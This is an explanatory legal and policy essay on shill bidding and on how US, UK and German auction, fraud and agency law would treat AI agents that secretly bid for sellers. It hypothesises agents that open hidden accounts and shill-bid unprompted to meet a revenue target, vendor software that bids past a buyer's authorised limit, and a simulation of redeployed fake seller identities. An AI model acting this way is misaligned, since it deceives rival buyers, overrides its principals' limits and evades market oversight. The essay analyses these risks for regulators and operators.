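# Shill Bidding as a Model for Governing AI Agents That Secretly Bid or Trade for a Seller

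## What shill bidding is and how software can do it

Shill bidding is secretly bidding on one's own goods at auction. The seller bids from a second account, or gets a friend or employee to bid, and the other bidders think the bid comes from an independent buyer. The seller does this to make a real buyer pay more, or to make demand look stronger than it is.

Shill bidding is older than the internet. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (2025), a study of which sale formats discourage it, describes salerooms where a hidden participant might signal with a wink or a tug at the auctioneer's coat. Online auctions made shill bidding easier because people trade under account names that others can't readily check. The same study cites a 2020 estimate, from a sample of car auctions on eBay Motors, that about 9 percent of bidders were shills and 22 percent of listings contained shill bids.

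A shill bid is a bid made by or for the seller, without notice to other bidders, to raise the price or make demand look stronger. Most of the difficulty comes from the hidden link, the undisclosed tie between the bidder and the seller, because the bid itself looks like any other. PPC Land, a news site on digital advertising, explains that a shill bid enters the auction and moves the price with no real buyer behind it.

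Rules against shill bidding developed to deal with people who bid for the seller, such as relatives, roommates and staff. A seller can now use software that runs on an AI model to bid instead, and restart it under a new name if the marketplace bans it. The market operator (the company that runs the marketplace, exchange or auction) then has to decide whether the old rules apply to the software.

### One watch, three buyers

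Suppose a seller auctions a watch, with open bidding that rises in steps of $10. Three real bidders are willing to pay up to $1,000, $800 and $600. The other two drop out once the bidding passes their limits, so the bidder with the $1,000 limit wins at $810 and pays $190 less than they were willing to.

Now the seller adds a hidden bidder with a limit of $950. Nothing changes until the price reaches $810, when the hidden account bids higher. It eventually offers $950, the real buyer offers $960, and the hidden account stops. The buyer pays the seller $150 more for the same watch. A hidden limit of $700 would not have raised the price, because the $800 bidder would have pushed it past that anyway. To be useful to the seller, the hidden limit has to be between just above $800 and just under $1,000.

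The seller does not know where that range ends. If the hidden account bids $1,010 and the real buyer gives up, the seller has won their own watch, has to put it back on sale, and owes the market operator its fee. If the fee were 10 percent, it would be $101. If the watch then sold for $810 at a second auction, the mistake would cost the seller only that $101. When the trick works, the seller gains $135 (the extra $150 less the fee on it). Considering only those two outcomes, the seller comes out ahead on average if the hidden bidding stops in time in more than about 43 percent of auctions. This calculation leaves out the chance of getting caught and the chance that the real buyer has bought a different watch before the second auction.

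*Shill Bidding Prevention in Decentralized Auctions Using Smart Contracts* (2025) describes shills who make many small bids, often straight after a genuine one, to make the auction look lively while reducing their risk of winning. A person needs patience to do this, but software can do it easily.

The watch auction works much like a sealed second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays about what the second-highest bidder offered. In both, a losing bid sets the price, so a seller who can place that bid can raise the price. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder pays their own bid, so a hidden losing bid cannot raise the price of that sale. However, Foscari, Tullii and Perchet (2026) show in *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* that fake bids can still make it harder for a repeat buyer to learn how much to offer.

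### Bid rigging, reserve prices and wash trades

In bid rigging, by contrast, buyers collude to keep the price down. If the $1,000 bidder persuaded the $800 bidder to stay out, the watch would sell for $610, and the seller would be the victim. According to PPC Land, prosecutors treat bid rigging as an antitrust matter and shill bidding as fraud. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* points out that buyers can also profit by posing as several bidders. A cluster of fake accounts therefore does not by itself prove that the seller is behind them.

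A reserve price is more like a hidden bid. It is the lowest price at which the seller will sell, and it can be announced or secret. With an announced reserve of $950, the keenest buyer would get the watch for $950, which is $10 less than they paid when the seller bid secretly. Since the difference is so small, the objection to the hidden bid cannot be based on price alone. Buyers learn what the seller wants from an announced reserve, but a hidden bid misleads them into thinking that somebody else values the watch at $950, which matters a good deal to anyone who might resell it. A secret reserve conceals the seller's minimum price but does not make buyers believe in a rival who doesn't exist.

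Sellers may also prefer the hidden bid because it can save them fees. Where fees rise with the reserve price, a seller can set a low reserve and use shill accounts to raise the bidding to the price they want. *Shill Bidding Prevention in Decentralized Auctions Using Smart Contracts* describes this practice, along with sellers who use shill accounts to buy the item back when bidding stays low.

A wash trade is a completed trade with the same party on both sides, which creates a false record of demand or price. Unlike a shill bidder, who usually hopes to be outbid, a wash trader intends to win. But a shill bid that wins can become a wash trade. If the hidden account wins the watch at $1,010 and the seller lets the sale go through, the marketplace's history will include a sale at that price, which the seller can show the next buyer.

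### Agents, principals and false identities

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as bidding, negotiating or opening accounts, towards a goal someone has set. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with its available tools, and the model takes in the result before planning the next step. An ordinary bidding bot follows a fixed instruction, such as "add $10 whenever someone outbids this account, up to $950". A person using an agent can state just the result they want and leave the steps to the agent.

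The principal is the person or company an agent acts for. Attribution means showing which principal is behind an agent or account. Attributing a shill bid means proving the bidder's hidden link to the seller, which gets harder as the number of accounts grows.

A false identity is one of several accounts that look independent but have the same controller. Computer scientists call running many of them a Sybil attack. Such an attack does not require AI. PPC Land recounts a 2001 indictment of three men who had bid on each other's eBay art lots from more than 40 accounts, all opened with false details.

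Redeployment means starting a banned or distrusted agent again under a new identity. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated this in a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve AI buyers. One deceptive principal ran three, six or nine of the sellers and passed off poor cars as better ones. Each seller's reputation was the share of its last ten votes that were favorable. When a false identity's reputation fell below 0.3, the principal automatically replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8.

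With three false sellers, the principal took less than 5 percent of the market's revenue. With nine, it took between 10 and 17 percent, depending on which AI model did the buying. Buyers facing nine false sellers did resist by passing on suspicious listings, which cut bids from about ten per round to six. However, the simulation used fake sellers rather than fake bidders, and the researchers wrote the retire-and-replace rule into it. The results therefore show how redeployment affects a reputation system, but they are no evidence that an agent would think of the tactic unprompted.

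### Four arrangements

Sellers can have quite different relationships with the software that bids for them, and a rule that handles one well may fail to cover another. Four arrangements, all involving the same watch, show the range.

In arrangement A, the seller tells an agent to bid on the seller's own lot from another account. The instruction might be "bid on my watch up to $950, and don't let anyone know it's me". This is ordinary shill bidding, except that software places the bids. The seller intends the deception and chooses the limit, and anyone who gets access to the seller's records could find the instruction.

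In Arrangement B, the seller gives no such instruction. The seller sets only a revenue target, say $950 for the watch, and gives the agent access to email, payment and the marketplace. The agent opens bidding accounts itself and uses them, and the seller may never learn how the price reached $960. In *SoK*, a survey of security risks in commerce by AI agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort agents into four levels by how much people leave to them. At the lowest level the software only advises, while at the highest people set goals and constraints, and nobody approves individual transactions. Arrangement B is at the highest level, and it is hard to say who, if anyone, decided to cheat.

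In arrangement C, one vendor's software serves both the seller and the bidders, and its bidding side favors the seller. Suppose the software bids for both the $1,000 buyer and the $800 buyer and has both their limits. It could bid up to $950 for the second buyer, well past what that buyer authorized, because the first buyer will almost certainly go higher. The watch then sells to the first buyer for $960. This requires no fake account, since both bidders are real customers. The second buyer pays nothing and so has little reason to complain that the software ignored their limit.

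Something like the vendor's position in arrangement C has already arisen in advertising, where software auctions ad space. According to court filings by the ad company Teads, as summarized by PPC Land, Google launched a program called Project Bernanke in 2013 that lowered the second-highest bid from Google's own buying service and raised the highest before both entered Google's own exchange. Google contests this, and no defendant in such cases has accepted the label of shill bidding. The parallel is that one company was on both sides of the auction, but lowering the second bid in a second-price auction would tend to hurt the seller, whereas shill bidding hurts buyers.

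Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that customers would notice an agent secretly working for the seller. Anthropic had its Claude models trade belongings for 69 employees, with Claude on both sides and no human sign-off on any deal. The experiment did not favor sellers as such, but in two of its four runs it randomly gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. People rated the fairness of their deals almost identically whichever model had acted for them. This was a small, friendly market among colleagues, and a weak negotiator is not the same as a disloyal one, but the two could look much alike to a customer.

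In arrangement D, an agent openly bids for the seller up to an announced limit. For example, the listing states that the seller's agent may bid up to $900, the agent bids to that limit, and the keenest buyer gets the watch for $910. Auction houses have long had a human equivalent, called vendor bidding or chandelier bidding. These bids move the price just as hidden ones do, but the law treats them differently because they are disclosed. A buyer who has read the notice knows that any bid up to $900 may come from the seller and can give it less weight. A rule written without considering arrangement D could easily ban every seller's agent, including some that deceive nobody.

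### Why the question arises now

In 2026 agents that buy, sell and negotiate online became ordinary consumer products. In March Meta (2026) gave sellers on Facebook Marketplace tools that draft a listing from photographs, suggest a price and answer buyers' questions about availability. In September it launched Muse, a personal agent whose jobs include bargaining for the user and paying with the user's card, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that about 61 million US consumers start their shopping research with AI, and that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases while Amazon keeps outside agents off its site. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Muse, according to Bishop's *Amazon blocks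 Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). The restaurant-booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). eBay had begun blocking some outside agents by November. Apetrei's *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* (2026) describes one affected person who had been using Muse for weeks to compile a daily list of watches for sale.

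None of this is evidence of shill bidding by AI agents. Stripe, which handles Muse's payments, says the user has to approve the total of every purchase. That protects the cardholder, but not rival bidders when the seller is the one approving the bid. A seller who builds an agent from freely available software can also leave out the approval step. Mao and colleagues describe one such open-source framework, OpenClaw, in which the agent can hold its own digital wallet and make payments from it.

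Anyone who runs or supervises a market needs to know whether the old rule against shill bidding covers these agents, and whether it still works when a seller can replace a banned bidder in minutes at almost no cost. The answer may be yes to one question and no to the other. A rule could plainly cover arrangement A but deter nobody, because the operator cannot tell whose account it is. Arrangement C could be easy to trace to one well-known vendor and still fall outside a rule that covers only bids by the seller.

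## Decide whether auction and fraud law reaches the agent's bid

The plain wording of American auction law covers the secret bid that the seller orders in arrangement A. British auction law very probably covers it too, although its wording fits software less well. No court in either country appears to have ruled on a shill bid by an AI agent, so both conclusions are based on the statutes and on cases about people.

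### The American wording

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model commercial law that US states adopt as their own statutes. Its section on auctions, 2-328, applies in every state except Louisiana, according to PPC Land. New York's text, published in the New York State Senate's *Sale by Auction* (2014), is typical. Subsection 4 gives the buyer a remedy if the auctioneer "knowingly receives a bid on the seller's behalf", or if the seller "makes or procures such a bid". The buyer has no remedy under this subsection if bidders had notice that the seller reserved the right to bid.

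"Makes or procures" easily covers bids placed through software. A seller who gives an agent an account and a limit of $950 has either made the agent's bid with a tool or procured it, meaning brought it about. The phrase applies regardless of who or what enters the bid, so a court need not decide whether an agent is a person. The word "knowingly" applies only to the auctioneer. Kershen's *Horse-Tradin'* (1984), a law review study of bidding at livestock auctions, notes that a buyer has the same remedies against a seller who procured a bid whether or not the auctioneer knew about it. The buyer also does not have to prove that the price went up.

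Under Kershen's test, a bidder is a shill if the seller has promised to protect the bidder from having to pay. An agent that spends the seller's own money always meets this test, because a winning bid just returns the watch to the seller. Partial protection counts too. If the seller promises a friend that the friend will never pay more than $800, whatever the friend's agent bids, Kershen would treat every bid above $800 as a shill bid. Several courts have hesitated to go that far, but none of their cases involved a deceived rival bidder.

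Under the same test, someone who owns the watch jointly with others can bid for it if the other owners would hold that person to the full price. This exception carries some risk for an operator, because in 1981 North Dakota's Supreme Court sided with a buyer after a partner in the business selling the goods had bid without telling anyone whom the bid was for.

### The British wording

Unless bidders are notified that the seller may bid, section 57 of the UK's *Sale of Goods Act 1979* makes it unlawful "for the seller to bid himself or to employ any person to bd", and for the auctioneer to knowingly take such a bid. In British statutes "person" includes companies, but software is not a legal person. A seller who used an AI agent could therefore argue that the seller neither placed a bid nor employed a person to place one.

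This argument is weak in arrangement A. The agent cannot own a watch or owe money for one, so its bid must belong to someone else, and the seller chose the limit and supplied the account. When buyers let eBay's automatic bidding raise their offers up to a maximum, the bids are still theirs. If the seller hires a company to run the agent, the company is a "person" and the second half of the phrase applies as well. The argument is stronger in arrangement B, where the seller never asked for a bid.

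British judges have also considered a bid's effect rather than just its form. In *Heathcote Ball & Co (Commercial Auctions) Ltd v Barry* (2000), the England and Wales Court of Appeal considered an auction of two new engine analysers without a reserve price. The highest bid was £200 each, and the auctioneer withdrew them because he thought they were worth more. The court held that this was "tantamount to bidding on behalf of the seller". If withdrawing a lot can amount to a seller's bid, a bid from the seller's own software presumably can too.

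If the seller does give notice, section 57(6) allows "the seller or any one person on his behalf" to bid. Suppose the seller of the watch gives notice and runs three agents from three accounts. If the agents are only tools, the seller is the sole bidder and has arguably kept within the limit. But the three accounts could bid against one another and make it look as if three people want the watch. The limit makes most sense if it is meant to let a seller defend a price without faking competition, and on that reading three accounts are too many. The wording does not settle this, so a seller is safest using one account and labelling it. The permission covers either the seller or one other person, so a seller who has someone else bid should not bid too.

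### Which bid was the last honest one?

A British buyer may treat the sale as fraudulent, which in practice means cancelling it and recovering the money. An American buyer can also cancel, or keep the goods "at the price of the last good faith bid". Lawyers disagree about which bid that is. The official comments on the section, reproduced in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Sale by auction*, do not explain the phrase. Kershen found no explanation from the drafters either, but suggests they took the idea from an 1850 case in which the US Supreme Court let a buyer pay only the last bid made before the seller's bids began.

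In the watch auction, the hidden account started bidding after the real buyer had offered $810, and the watch sold for $960. On a literal reading, the last good-faith bid is the buyer's own $960, since the buyer made it honestly and before the sale closed, so the buyer would save nothing. Kershen rejects this reading because the seller would lose nothing by cheating, and instead uses the last genuine bid before the seller's first one. That bid was $810, so the buyer keeps the watch and recovers $150.

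The result is quite different if the hidden account starts early. Suppose it bids $410 just after the real buyer has offered $400. The other real bidders continue until the last of them drops out at $800, and the hidden account then pushes the price to $960 as before. Kershen would let the buyer have the watch for $400, reasoning that the false bid induced every bid after it, including those from honest rivals. Without the shill, the price would have been $810, so the seller ends up $410 worse off.

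Other lawyers have treated the honest rival's bid differently. In 1869 a New Jersey judge leaned toward the view that it cured the fraud, which would leave the buyer unable even to cancel. Missouri's Supreme Court rejected that view, and Kershen found no later court that accepted it. William Hawkland, who wrote a leading treatise on the Code, argued in 1964 that the rival had made the last good-faith bid and could claim the goods, so the $800 bidder would get the watch. He had dropped the argument by 1982.

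Another approach, used in German law, is to remove the seller's bids and calculate the price from the rest. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an eBay seller had used a second account to bid against a customer for a used Volkswagen Golf. The only other outside bid was €1, and the court held that the customer had bought the car for €1.50. For the watch, this method gives a price of $810 whether the hidden account starts bidding early or late.

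The German method compensates the buyer more accurately. The $800 bidder was willing to pay $800 regardless of what the hidden account did, so that bid doesn't seem to be a product of the fraud. Kershen's reading is a better deterrent. It is also easier to apply because a court needs only the order of the bids, and an online market's records show exactly when the hidden account first bid. Kershen argues that courts should look at nothing else, since evidence about what people might have bid is speculative. This reading would also be hardest on sellers whose software makes many small early bids to liven up an auction.

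That reading doesn't cover a case where the hidden account opens the bidding, because there is no earlier genuine bid to go back to. Kershen would let the buyer either cancel or take the watch at the shill's opening price, so a seller could limit the loss by having the agent open at $700. Hawkland would instead have the court hear evidence about what the buyer would have bid.

The hidden account may also win by mistake, say at $1,010. A Rhode Island court in 1915 and a New York court in 1963 treated this as the seller withdrawing the item, which left the best genuine bidder with nothing. Both courts applied the law from before the Code. Kershen objects that a seller who feared discovery could escape the remedy by bidding until the hidden account won. An agent could do this automatically, and the seller would pay the marketplace's fee. Kershen would let the best genuine bidder have the watch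 for $810 in this case too.

Shill bids on one lot can affect later lots. A seller with ten similar watches might use a hidden account only on the first, to set a high price for the other nine. American courts have presumed that shill bidding affected later lots if the sales took place on the same day, in one continuous auction and with similar goods, unless the seller proves otherwise. Buyers of the later lots can cancel, but Kershen would not let them claim a lower price, because all the bids on those lots were genuine and there is no earlier price to return to.

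### Notice, and the agent that bids openly

Both statutes allow a seller to bid after giving notice, so the open agent in arrangement D, with its announced limit of $900, is lawful if the notice is good enough. Under the Code, a seller gives notice by taking the steps reasonably needed to inform the other person.

Kershen argued that horse-sale catalog notices such as "The right to bid is reserved by all consignors" were inadequate. Bidders need to know which bids come from the seller, or they must suspect everyone. Kershen would require the auctioneer to introduce the seller's agents to the room, or the catalog to print their names and photographs alongside the notice. No court had decided the point directly, and one might well be more lenient.

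For an online auction, the nearest equivalent is a label next to every bid from the seller's account. A statement in the site's terms that sellers may use agents would fail Kershen's test. The listing in arrangement D might also fail if it discloses the $900 limit but not the account. The listing's notice would not cover a bid of $910 at all.

Announcing a reserve price does not replace this notice. Section 57 treats a reserve and a right to bid separately, and Kershen reads the Code the same way. Kershen argues that if the seller advertises the watch as having no reserve, no notice can make the seller's bids lawful, because the seller has already committed to selling to the highest genuine bidder.

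### Sales that auction law does not cover

Both statutes cover sales of goods, not land, services or advertising space, and it is doubtful whether they apply to things like domain names. The American subsection also exempts forced sales, such as a bank's auction of a repossessed horse. According to Kershen, this is because the bank's bids reduce what the borrower still owes.

A timed online listing that goes to the highest bidder looks like a sale by auction, even without a hammer. It is less clear that the marketplace is the auctioneer, since it may only run the software and its terms may disclaim any larger role. A buyer suing the seller can usually ignore this question, but it matters to the marketplace, because an auctioneer must not knowingly take the seller's bids. If software accepts a bid with no human involved, the marketplace probably does not have that knowledge. It would find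 it hard to deny knowing, though, if its fraud team had already confirmed the hidden link between bidder and seller and let the auction run.

British auctioneers can also face large claims when a sale has no reserve. In the engine analyser case, the auctioneer had to pay the bidder £27,600, the machines' £28,000 price when new minus the £400 bid, although they sold for only £1,500 a few days later. One of the two judges stressed that the figure depended on unusual evidence, but the duty to sell to the highest genuine bidder did not. The court relied on an 1859 case in which a horse's owner had bid 61 guineas against a genuine bid of 60.

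A website can count as an auction under one law but not another. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive counts a sale as a public auction only if consumers can attend in person, and the UK has kept that definition. A consumer who buys from a business in an online-only auction therefore usually has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. Withdrawing is often simpler than proving who was behind a rival bid.

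Neither auction statute applies to fixed-price or negotiated sales. Suppose the seller lists the watch at "$1,000 or best offer" and has an agent pose as a second buyer who has offered $950. The trick is the same as in a shill bid, but there is no auction, so the real buyer has to rely on general fraud or consumer law.

### What fraud and consumer law add

US federal prosecutors mostly use the wire fraud statute, which covers schemes to obtain money by false pretenses using interstate communications. It applies to any kind of sale, whether a person or a program sends the message. Prosecutors must prove intent to defraud, and in arrangement A the instruction "don't let anyone know it's me" would be good evidence of that. The maximum sentence is now 20 years for each count.

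States add their own consumer protection laws, and New York prosecutors have used antitrust law, which also covers bid rigging, against shill bidding. JURIST's *Eight eBay sellers to pay restitution, fines for phony bidding* (2004) reports that a former auction gallery owner pleaded guilty to combination in restraint of trade, a felony with a maximum sentence of four years in prison.

According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. v. EBlock Corporation*, EBlock bought the assets of a California car auction company in November 2020 and kept many of its staff. Some of them were already working with a used-car wholesaler to rig bids and place shill bids in online auctions. EBlock found out in January 2021 and took steps to stop it, but the conduct continued until about February 2022. Prosecutors charged the company with bid rigging and wire fraud, and it entered a deferred prosecution agreement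 in January 2026. The case did not involve AI, but EBlock was charged even though it had tried to stop employees it inherited, so an operator that knowingly leaves a shill agent running should not expect much leniency.

Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a false representation counts even if only an automated system receives it, so sending the bid only to other software is no defense. The prosecution must still prove that someone was dishonest and meant to make a gain or cause a loss.

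In UK consumer law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned misleading practices by traders under a new regime since April 2025. The competition authority can fine a business up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has similar bans, including one on traders who falsely present themselves as consumers. That ban fits a dealer whose agent poses as a private collector to bid on the dealer's own lots. Both regimes apply to businesses dealing with consumers, so they do not cover a private seller with one watch. EU countries prosecute fraud under their own criminal laws.

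### How the rules have worked against people

Most of the best-known cases ended in guilty pleas or settlements, so they are better evidence of what authorities will pursue than of how a judge would interpret a disputed phrase.

An eBay lawyer quoted by CBS News called the 2001 eBay art case the first criminal case over online shill bidding. Prosecutors charged Kenneth Walton, Kenneth Fetterman and Scott Beach over hundreds of auctions between November 1998 and June 2000, with bids totaling $450,000. E-Commerce Times' *Two Men Plead Guilty to eBay Art Scam* reports more than 50 phony bids on a single painting. Walton pleaded guilty to seven counts of fraud and Beach to four, and Fetterman later got almost four years in prison. The painting was also a forgery, so the case does not show how severely a court would punish shill bidding alone.

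New York's 2007 case against the jeweler Ezra Dweck and his firm, EMH Group, is closer to arrangement A. The state alleged that Dweck's employees placed more than 232,000 bids worth about $5 million in roughly a year and raised prices by as much as 20 percent, according to Haines's *eBay jewellery store fined $400,000 for shill bidding* (The Register, 2007). Dweck gave them spreadsheets listing the items to bid on, according to Digital Trends' *eBay Shill Bidder Agrees to $400K Fine*. If an agent replaced the employees, the spreadsheets would be its instructions. EMH paid $300,000 in restitution and a $100,000 fine, and agreed to stay out of online auctions for four years. Haines reports that the company denied the claims, and no court tested them.

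Authorities also pursue much smaller sellers. In 2004 a father and son paid $10,000 for placing 170 phony bids in 165 of their own eBay auctions, according to a case record from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general. One buyer paid $999 for a signed baseball bat, $175 more than the previous high bid. New York measured that buyer's loss much as Kershen would. Ohio has indicted a seller accused of using fake identities to bid on 760 items and raising prices by about $9,000 in total, or $12 an item, according to Used Car News' *State AG Announces Bid Rigging Indictment*. The charges include identity fraud, which may also fit sellers who open accounts for their agents in other people's names.

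Nelson Brady, vice president of SnapNames, an auction site for expired domain names, placed shill bids there under the name "Hank Alvarez" from 2005 to 2009. The company sued him for $33 million and claimed he was trying to earn a $1.5 million performance bonus, according to Domain Incite. It offered customers the difference between what they had paid and what they would have paid without his bids, plus interest. This is close to the German method, although the company chose it voluntarily. SnapNames settled a customers' class action on the same terms in 2010, and also settled with Brady, according to TheDomains' *SnapNames/Oversee.net Settle Class Action, Settles Case With Brady* (2010).

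Brady may have used software to bid. TheDomains' *12000 Auctions, 8900 Bidders and 350000 Bids* (2009) started from a total of 50,000 auctions, calculated that he bid in about 48 a day during the first 26 months, and concluded that he had used a script. This is a blogger's inference, and the total may be too high. A news report, *SnapNames sues former VP for $33 million, alleging he rigged website auctions*, gives 36,000 affected auctions, which would lower the rate to about 34 a day, still a lot for an executive to do by hand. If he did automate the bids, it made no apparent difference to his legal position, since SnapNames sued him personally over the account's bids.

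## Decide who answers when nobody told the agent to bid

In arrangement B, an agent with only a revenue target placed shill bids on its own, and in arrangement C a vendor's software did so while bidding for its own customers. Even if no person chose those bids, someone must still decide whose bids they were and, separately, whether anyone was at fault. A buyer who wants to cancel the sale may need to show only that the bid was the seller's, while a prosecutor must also prove a guilty state of mind.

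### The agent as the seller's tool

The simplest approach treats software as a tool, so whatever it does is the act of the person using it. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, takes this view of computer programs, even when a program malfunctions unexpectedly. The hidden bids in arrangement B would then be the seller's own bids, which both auction statutes cover.

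Unlike an ordinary tool, though, the agent chooses what to do. The seller in arrangement B set a target, and the same agent might have met it by taking better photographs instead of bidding. But the seller also chose a tool that could do either, and keeps the money it brings in. If the bids don't count as the seller's, the buyer bears the loss despite having had no say.

Air Canada argued the opposite after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on legal defenses involving AI. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The claim was small, and the chatbot was on the airline's own website, whereas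 a shill bid comes from an account that appears to be somebody else's.

The UN's commission on international trade law has turned the tool approach into a draft statute for countries to adopt, the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under it, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who an automated action is attributed to. If they haven't, it is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change that.

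The seller might reply that the purpose was selling, not bidding. Under the guide, courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known about the particular action. These factors point to the seller in arrangement B. The rule also applies whether or not a contract results, so it should cover a losing bid.

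An optional article lets a party disown an automated action it could not reasonably have expected, but only if the other party knew or should have known that the action was unexpected. A buyer who thinks the rival bidder is genuine does not know that the seller didn't expect the bid, so the article would not help the seller much.

The model law has no force until a country enacts it. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth also has a model law, meant to help its members adopt this one. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted contract terms for businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, though as of May the European Law Institute had not approved them. A market operator need not wait for any of this because, according to UNCITRAL's guide, a platform's rules can contain the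 agreed procedure. The operator can state in those rules that every bid by a seller's agent counts as the seller's bid.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has outlawed Air Canada's argument. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. The bill that created the section, AB 316, passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The law is mostly a precaution, since the Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defense.

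AB 316 creates no new liability. A buyer still has to prove every part of a claim, and the law applies only to civil cases. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, had objected that courts might read the bill as barring all evidence about the AI. The legislature amended the bill in September 2025, and defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

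The seller in arrangement B therefore can't use "the agent did it" as a defense in a California court, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Much of the seller's defense would depend on whether that is true.

### The seller as the agent's principal

If a human assistant had placed the same bids to meet the same target, the seller would usually be liable even without knowing about them. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their work, and bidding up the seller's watch to meet a target the seller set is well within that scope. Extending this rule to AI agents would make the seller liable in arrangement B without proof that the seller did anything wrong.

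However, legal agency is a relationship between two persons, and software is not a person. It can't agree to act for someone, and nobody can sue it. Desai and Riedl (*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, 2026) argue against applying agency law to software directly. They instead use the law as a list of harms to prevent through engineering. One of their tools is the API, the controlled interface through which one program uses another's services. On a marketplace, the interface could refuse any bid from an agent on its own seller's lots. This would stop bids from accounts openly linked to the agent, but not from accounts the agent hides.

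A court could hold a seller liable for a program's bids, as agency law does for a human assistant's, without treating the program as a person. If it did not, a seller could escape liability by replacing the assistant with a program. Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly argue in *The Phantom Agent* that attributing an AI's conduct to people achieves in practice what legal personhood is meant to achieve.

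The economist Shruti Rajagopalan also thinks personhood is irrelevant. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find and question. The harder problem is that an AI agent sometimes has no such person behind it. This matters less for shill bidding than for many other harms, because somebody has to own the watch and collect the money, but it may still be hard to prove that this person's agent ran the hidden account.

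### Carelessness

A buyer could also argue that the seller was negligent in giving an agent a revenue target, a payment card and the power to open accounts without limiting how it used them. American judges sometimes test for negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. In the watch auction, the shill bids cost the buyer $150. If an unrestricted agent had a 1 in 50 chance of placing them, the expected harm would be $3 per auction.

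In a minute or two, a seller can tell the agent never to bid on the seller's own lots and block it from opening accounts, and these settings apply to every later sale. Leaving them out looks careless even if the risk is quite low. Reading everything the agent does would cost far more than $3 of the seller's time, so a court probably wouldn't expect it for a single watch, though it might expect more of a dealer who sells thousands.

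The main difficulty is that courts in the US and Britain are reluctant to award damages for negligence when the only loss is money and the parties have no special relationship. This is a bigger problem for someone who lost the auction, or who later overpaid for a similar watch because of the inflated price, than for the winning buyer, who has a contract with the seller and may be able to cancel it under auction law. An operator can avoid part of the problem by making the two precautions a condition of selling with an agent, so that leaving them out is a breach of contract.

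### Finding a state of mind behind software

Fraud usually requires knowledge or intent. In cases involving software, courts have already looked for either in the people who designed the software.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange left it with too few orders. B2C2's trading program then sold ether at about 250 times the going rate, because its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program lacked market data. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake. Because the programs had no knowledge, the majority considered what the programmer knew, from when he wrote the program until it made the trades. He hadn't expected anyone to trade at those prices by mistake, so B2C2 won. The one dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought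 on seeing the trades.

In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld Michael Coscia's conviction for spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts. Coscia's programs placed large orders to move prices, canceled them within a fraction of a second, and profited from small orders on the other side of the market. His programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act like a decoy. The programs' design and Coscia's instructions showed what he intended for all of the orders, so prosecutors did not have to show that he had thought about any particular one.

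*Coscia* fits arrangement A well because the seller, like Coscia, gave instructions that show intent. Arrangement B is harder. The Singapore judges relied on the trading programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output. An AI agent may choose a tactic that nobody wrote down, and the seller may have had only a number in mind at the start.

The *Quoine* majority's time span continues until the trade, so it can include what a seller learns from earlier sales. If the seller reads the agent's log after the first watch auction, sees the hidden accounts, and uses the same agent to sell a second watch, the seller knows about the accounts during the second sale. Refusing to look may not protect the seller. The US Supreme Court held in 2011 that people count as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A seller who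 turns off the log after a suspicious sale could meet that test, but one who never thought to check would not.

UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule for inferring a person's state of mind from a system's design and the circumstances of its use, but dropped it and left the matter to judges. Other proposals start with the software. Gervais and Nay propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional, and Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a legal fiction for tracing culpability through AI systems. Either could help a court describe what the agent did in arrangement B, but it would seem odd to imprison a seller for an intention found only in the agent.

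### Objective standards in place of intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would drop the search for intent. They warn that if liability depends on intention and AI has none, people could gain immunity by using AI. They would instead hold the people and companies that design and use AI to objective standards, which judge conduct by its results or by what a reasonable person would have done. These standards would also apply to the decision to use AI at all.

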